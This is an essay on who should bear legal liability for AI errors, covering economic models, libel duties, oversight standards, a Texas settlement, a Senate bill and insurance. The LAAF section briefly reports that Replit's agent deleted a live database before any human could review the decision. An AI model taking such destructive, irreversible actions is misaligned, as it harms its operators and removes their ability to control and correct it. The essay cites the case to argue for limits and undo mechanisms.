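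An expert who has to compensate the client for an AI system's error has good reason to check its output whenever the check is worth its cost. But the developer then spends nothing on accuracy, because customers can't see an improvement and won't pay more for it. If the developer has to compensate the client, it spends money to avoid compensation claims, but an expert who can make the developer pay may stop checking.

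Making deployers liable therefore helps only if it leads them to monitor the AI. De Chiara and colleagues concentrate on high-risk decisions, where the risky option is a bad bet without further information (*q* is greater than *V*/(*H* + *d*)). For these, deployer liability can be the better rule only if checking is effective enough for its price,

*m*/*k* ≥ *q*(*H* + *d*) / (*V* × [*q*(*H* + *d*) − *V*]),

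and if the AI's accuracy before any extra spending falls within a middle range. Below that range a liable expert ignores the AI's advice, and above it the expert follows the advice unchecked. Even inside the range, developer liability becomes the better rule once the technology is good enough. For less risky decisions it is always better, because experts would follow a favourable recommendation without checking under either rule.

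The paper illustrates this with *V* = 4, *d* = 4, *H* = 20, *q* = 0.3, *m* = 0.8 and *k* = 0.2. Suppose 1,000 clients need a decision and the AI's accuracy starts at 0.5. The risky option would succeed for 700 of them and harm 300. The AI recommends it for 525 of the 700 and 75 of the 300. An expert who is liable checks all 600 recommendations, at a total cost of 120, and discards those exposed as hallucinations. That leaves 385 successes and 15 harmed clients. Each success is worth 4 and each harmful decision costs 20 (the benefit of 4 minus losses of 24), so the net benefit is

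385 × 4 − 15 × 20 − 120 = 1,120.

If the developer is liable instead, it spends 200 to raise accuracy to 0.63, and the expert doesn't check. The table applies the paper's formulas to both rules.

| Starting accuracy | Who is liable | Does the expert check? | Successes | Harmed clients | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Deployer | Yes | 385 | 15 | 1,120 |
| 0.5 | Deployer | No, if checking is impossible | 525 | 75 | 600 |
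| 0.5 | Developer | No | 572 | 55 | 987 |
| 0.8 | Deployer | Yes | 574 | 6 | 2,044 |
| 0.8 | Developer | No | 662 | 16 | 2,189 |

With these values, developer liability becomes the better rule at a starting accuracy of about 0.65, even though more clients are harmed, because checking also discards recommendations that were right by luck. In the model, a fully compensated injury counts like any other cost. A hospital regulator might reasonably prefer the rule with 6 injuries to the one with 16.

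The result depends heavily on the cost of checking. At a starting accuracy of 0.5, developer liability would be the better rule if each check cost more than about 0.42 instead of 0.2. Looking up a case citation takes little effort, which supports the courts' strictness with lawyers. The result also depends on the expert stopping checks once the developer pays, because the expert has little reputation at stake. An expert with more to lose might keep checking under either rule.

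Another assumption is that customers can't observe the developer's spending on accuracy. If they could, they would pay more for a better system, and deployer liability would produce the right amount of both checking and investment. The model also has only one expert, but a real developer's improvement protects every customer at once, which strengthens the case for making developers pay.

De Chiara and colleagues consider a compromise that makes the deployer liable unless it checked the answer, and the developer liable if it did. This keeps experts alert while giving the developer a reason to improve the AI. But the deployer has to prove that it checked, and may run pointless checks to shift liability to the developer. Once the AI is accurate enough that nobody checks it, the developer escapes liability and again has no reason to spend money on improving it.

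### A duty to block a claim after notice

The economic model has little bearing on the cases of MacIsaac and Starbuck, because Google was both developer and deployer and there was no expert in between. In *Large Libel Models*, Volokh (2023) argues that existing American law supports two duties that such a company owes to the people its system defames: to block known falsehoods and to design the system with reasonable care.

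The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* describes how blocking would work. A man whom Volokh calls R.R. finds that a chatbot has invented a federal prosecution of him, along with quotations from real publications. He tells the company, whose staff can search news databases and see that the quotations don't exist. They add the accusation to a table of claims that the system must not display. Software compares each new answer with the table and removes any match before the user sees it, without changing the model.

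A company that ignored such a warning would risk a finding of actual malice. Volokh compares it to the newspaper in Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton (1989), which accused a man without listening to tapes that might have cleared him. He also points out that American bookshops can be liable for a libellous book once they know what it contains.

The filter would miss some rewordings and would sometimes remove harmless sentences that mention R.R., but Volokh replies that the law should require only reasonable steps and that the company should have to prove that filtering is impractical. Developers already filter other kinds of unwanted output. People who deliberately get around the filter are likely to know that the result is unreliable.

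Companies would have to pay staff to read complaints, including dishonest ones from people who want to hide true accusations. Volokh limits that burden by exempting real disputes of fact. He is inclined to think a company should not have to investigate who is right if its system accurately reports an accusation from a credible source. The Munich court was stricter and required Google to show that damaging customer complaints were probably true.

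This duty doesn't require any explanation from the model. The person complaining supplies the false claim, a human checks it against outside sources, and a log records whether the system repeats it. But the duty begins only after the first false claim, and each new one requires a new notice.

### Liability for careless design

Volokh's second duty would apply before anyone complains. Developers could use software to check that each quotation appears in the training data or on the web. The Allen Institute's tracing tool shows that such a lookup is feasible for exact wording. If it proved impractical, the system could stop using quotation marks, which readers take to mean that the words are real.

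In *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, Volokh describes asking GPT-4 for American law professors who had been convicted of crimes. It named a real professor and said he had faced allegations of plagiarism. When Volokh asked for more detail, it withdrew the claim and apologised. A system that corrects itself when questioned could perhaps run that second check automatically whenever an answer accuses somebody of misconduct. Kalai and colleagues have since tested a similar safeguard, though it also lost some correct answers.

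Volokh also looks at whether a developer has considered the risk. OpenAI's 100-page technical report on GPT-4, from March 2023, discussed hate speech, self-harm and attack planning but did not mention libel, defamation or reputation. No developer could now plausibly say that it had overlooked the problem.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability* warns that juries may misjudge which designs are feasible, and that even a successful defence is expensive. Developers might respond by making their systems say less about real people, which would withhold accurate information too. The richest companies could absorb the lawsuits, while new rivals could not. Volokh answers that makers of cars and other products raise the same objection, and the law generally still holds them liable. But he calls negligence liability for damage to reputation "a hard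 call", partly because a chatbot can't reliably tell a public figure from a private one.

Some would go further and give AI companies immunity, arguing that a chatbot's answer is a useful starting point for research. *The First Stab Theory* calls this perhaps the strongest argument for immunity. Volokh rejects it because many people will not treat the answer as a starting point, as John Goldberg explains in a review of the article for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. By contrast, officials who receive reports of suspected child abuse know they have to investigate, and American law protects people who make those reports in good faith.

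Goldberg thinks Volokh worries too much about excessive liability. A man who can prove that an employer rejected him because of a chatbot's false answer has a strong claim. Someone who learns from a friend that a chatbot defames her, without knowing who else has seen the answer, will struggle to prove that it harmed her. A prominent warning could make a judge still more sceptical. New design duties would not solve this problem.

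A claimant can challenge a design without learning why the model produced a particular sentence, as long as experts can still test the version that produced it.

### Duties that do not rest on one human reviewer

Both the economic model and many laws assume that a person can check what the AI produces. Nanda Min Htin, a lawyer who works on AI safety and privacy, argues that this is often unrealistic. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* describes a 2016 experiment in which a robot guided people through a simulated fire. Although the robot had already malfunctioned in front of them, every participant followed it towards a blocked exit and ignored a marked safe route.

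Some checks may be impossible for humans. If a hospital buys a system because it detects tumours that doctors can't see, a doctor has no obvious way to confirm its findings. In the economic model, *m* is then close to zero or *k* is very large, so making the doctor liable punishes the doctor without improving safety. Htin borrows the phrase "liability sponge" for a person who takes the blame for failures they could not have prevented.

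Htin would give the deployer and the developer separate duties. The deployer would have to design the work so that people can question the AI in practice. A court that uses software to predict reoffending might require judges to write down their own reasoning before they see the software's score, and to explain any difference. Staff would practise on examples of the system's failures, and the screen would show when a case is unlike those in the system's training data.

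Htin proposes that, when nobody can explain how an AI caused harm, courts presume the developer negligent unless the developer can prove that it followed a recognised standard, such as NIST's framework for managing AI risks. Texas already gives developers who comply with that framework some protection from liability. Under Htin's proposal, the developer and the deployer would also have to monitor the system after release, and deployers would report serious failures and near-misses to a shared database.

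The deployer would have to work more slowly and do more training, and the developer would have to run tests and write documentation. A more serious concern is that a company could complete the paperwork for a risk-management standard and still sell a system that makes many false claims. NIST's framework describes how to manage risk but sets no maximum error rate. Htin addresses this partly by treating compliance as only initial evidence of reasonable care, which a claimant could contest. Developers would also have to fix each failure discovered after release. That duty is easier to enforce than the duty to follow a process, because the database would show what the developer could have known.

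The presumption is well suited to a model whose output can't be explained, because a gap in the explanation triggers it. It would also require less of the claimant than the EU's presumption for complex products does.

Chaturvedi and colleagues propose a framework, LAAF, that uses records to establish who is accountable at each of four levels: the underlying model, the application built on it, human review, and governance. They trace a doctor's question about blood-thinning drugs through all four. The first level identifies the model's version. The application retrieves medical guidelines, links each claim to a source and abstains on one doubtful point. A named clinician deletes an unsupported sentence and records why. At the governance level, auditors later notice repeated abstentions on similar questions, and the hospital changes the system's settings.

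The application can select answers for review by measuring the share of each answer's claims that its sources support. In another example from Chaturvedi and colleagues, the guidelines support three of an answer's four claims, a score of 0.75. The deployer has set a minimum of 0.85, so the answer goes to a reviewer. They say the deployer must justify that minimum in writing, because a lower one saves reviewers' time but lets more errors through.

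Detailed logs contain sensitive information about patients and customers, and careful review takes up some of the time that the AI was meant to save. A hospital also cannot order a developer to hand over its training records or announce every change to the model. It can only choose another supplier, negotiate better terms or rely on the disclosures required by law. Accountability most often fails at the boundary between deployer and developer, according to Chaturvedi's team.

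LAAF relies on records that people and software keep as events happen, so the model doesn't need to give reasons. But its creators acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the whole framework in practice. It also assumes that a person reviews an answer before anyone acts on it. Replit's agent deleted a live database before anyone could review the decision. For such systems, the framework would need limits on what the agent may do and a way to undo its actions.

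### Published error rates

De Chiara and colleagues' result on visible accuracy gives an economic argument for telling customers how often a system errs. Consumer protection law can already punish a company that publishes a misleading figure. Texas used it, rather than an AI statute, in its 2024 case against Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarizes hospital patients' records.

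Pieces Technologies, a healthcare AI firm, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. At least four major Texas hospitals used its product, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate and might have deceived the hospitals. Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm over False Claims* (2024), but Pieces paid nothing in the settlement. It denied wrongdoing and stood by its figure, Healthcare Dive reports.

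Under the settlement, Pieces must clearly explain what its published measures mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. The agreement lasts five years, but The HIPAA Journal quotes the company as saying the state can end it after one year on request.

The advertised rate would be very expensive to verify. Suppose auditors check a random sample of summaries and find no severe errors. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below one in 100,000, they need a sample of about 300,000, because

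(1 − 0.00001)³⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5 per cent.

If each summary took two minutes to check (an invented figure), checking 300,000 would take 10,000 hours. Confirming a rate below one in 1,000 would take only about 3,000 summaries, or 100 hours. A regulator could therefore ask how large a company's sample was before arguing about any individual error. Pieces had announced a total of more than 5.4 million summaries, so even its own rate of one in 100,000 would have allowed up to about 54 severe errors.

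The figures depend heavily on what counts as severe, and companies can choose an easy test. A shared test that penalises wrong guesses more than abstentions would make the figures harder to manipulate and easier to compare.

Consumer law of this kind punishes companies for publishing a false error rate but not for withholding one, so a cautious company may publish nothing. A legal duty to publish would prevent that, and regulators could limit it to uses, such as medicine, where the cost of testing is easier to justify. The duty would still do little for someone like Holmen, because an average error rate would not have warned his neighbours that one particular story was false.

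Testers can count errors without any explanation from the model. Texas's settlement with Pieces concerned what the company had told its customers, and the state did not have to show why the software made mistakes.

### Product liability bills in Congress

In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act. It would classify AI systems as products, so that people could bring product liability claims over harm the systems cause, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Hawley's office. Developers would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about the product, and strictly liable for a system that was defective and unreasonably dangerous. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* says deployers would be liable if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused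 it.

According to PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act*, the bill would also restrict unfair contract terms in which customers give up their right to claim. It would override state law only where the two conflict, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. A passenger in Moffatt's position could therefore still rely on state rules about misleading statements, even if the airline had not modified the chatbot it bought.

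If developers were liable for these errors, they would pay for more testing and more lawsuits, and would probably raise prices to cover some of the expense. In the economic model, holding them liable makes sense if the AI is already fairly accurate or if customers can't easily check its claims. The case is weaker for legal citations, which lawyers can easily check.

Free speech is a harder problem because a chatbot mostly produces words. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026), written for the civil liberties group FIRE, discusses two people who ate poisonous mushrooms that their guidebook described as safe. Both needed liver transplants and sued the publisher. In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), a federal appeals court ruled for the publisher, reasoning that the ideas in a book are not a product and that publishers have no duty to investigate their accuracy.

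An AI developer could compare its chatbot to the guidebook, although the developer's own system composes the answers, whereas the publisher printed another person's work. The judges in *Winter* also treated aeronautical charts differently from the book, comparing them to a compass, and suggested that software might be a product if it failed to yield the result it was designed for. A chatbot sold for checking drug doses fits that description better than one that discusses politics. American courts may have to decide case by case whether a chatbot is a product, and European courts will have to apply the horseradish ruling in the same way.

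In a product liability case, the court examines the product's defects instead of what Lawfare calls the developer's "often-opaque practices". A claimant could therefore use repeated tests to show that a system was dangerous, even without an explanation of the answer from the model or its developer.

The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and no later step appears to be on record by early December 2026. It will very likely lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, but its supporters can introduce it again in the next one. Democrats, who will then control both chambers, are preparing legislation that may clarify when AI companies are responsible for harm, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has also circulated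 a draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue developers.

Other recent Senate proposals mainly address different dangers. A bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy would make developers and operators liable for hacking by AI agents, as Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. In September, senators were also discussing a duty of care for developers, under which the commerce secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes the aim as preventing catastrophes, which would not include errors such as an invented refund policy.

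That draft could still affect liability for ordinary false claims, because it would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Laws written specifically for AI, such as California's ban on using a system's autonomy as a defense, would be more likely to be overridden than general state law on defamation and negligence, which might survive.

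### Insurance

All these forms of liability depend on the responsible company being able to pay. De Chiara and colleagues acknowledge that the best rule would change if it could not. Insurance can cover damages that the company cannot pay, and it gives companies a financial reason to prevent errors before a court orders them to.

Htin describes insurers as applying Learned Hand's formula through their premiums. In an invented example, a clinic's chatbot has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing a $500,000 claim. The expected annual loss is $10,000, and an insurer might charge $14,000 to cover that loss, its own costs and its profit. If a $3,000 check on dosage answers halves the risk, the premium could fall to $7,000 and the clinic would save $4,000 overall. The clinic should compare the cost of the check with the reduction in its premium, although Htin's brief account implies a comparison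 with the whole premium.

Insurers also see claims from many companies, including failures that a single deployer would prefer to keep private. They can use that experience to decide which safeguards to require, such as logs or human review. Where no statute sets a standard, these requirements may become the standard in practice.

The insurance market has also moved toward excluding AI-related claims. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. One of them removes AI-related claims from the part of a general business policy that usually covers defamation. A company that adds a chatbot to its website may therefore wrongly believe that its ordinary policy covers the chatbot's false statements. If its contract with the developer also caps what it can recover, it may have to bear almost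 the whole loss.

Insurers are cautious because they lack past data and because one faulty update to a popular model could lead to claims against thousands of customers in the same week. Car crashes, by contrast, mostly happen independently, so an insurer can pay for them out of many drivers' premiums. Insurers can limit their exposure to simultaneous AI claims by capping their total payments and not covering too many companies that use the same model. In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began to offer specialist cover, developed by the company Armilla, for claims over AI tools that perform worse than they did in an initial assessment.

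Insurers don't need to know why a model made a particular error if they can estimate how often it makes errors that lead to insurance claims. Their estimates become less reliable each time the developer changes the model, so an insurer has good reason to demand notice of updates and new test results. Small deployers may be unable to get either from the developer, and then have to pay more for cover or go without.
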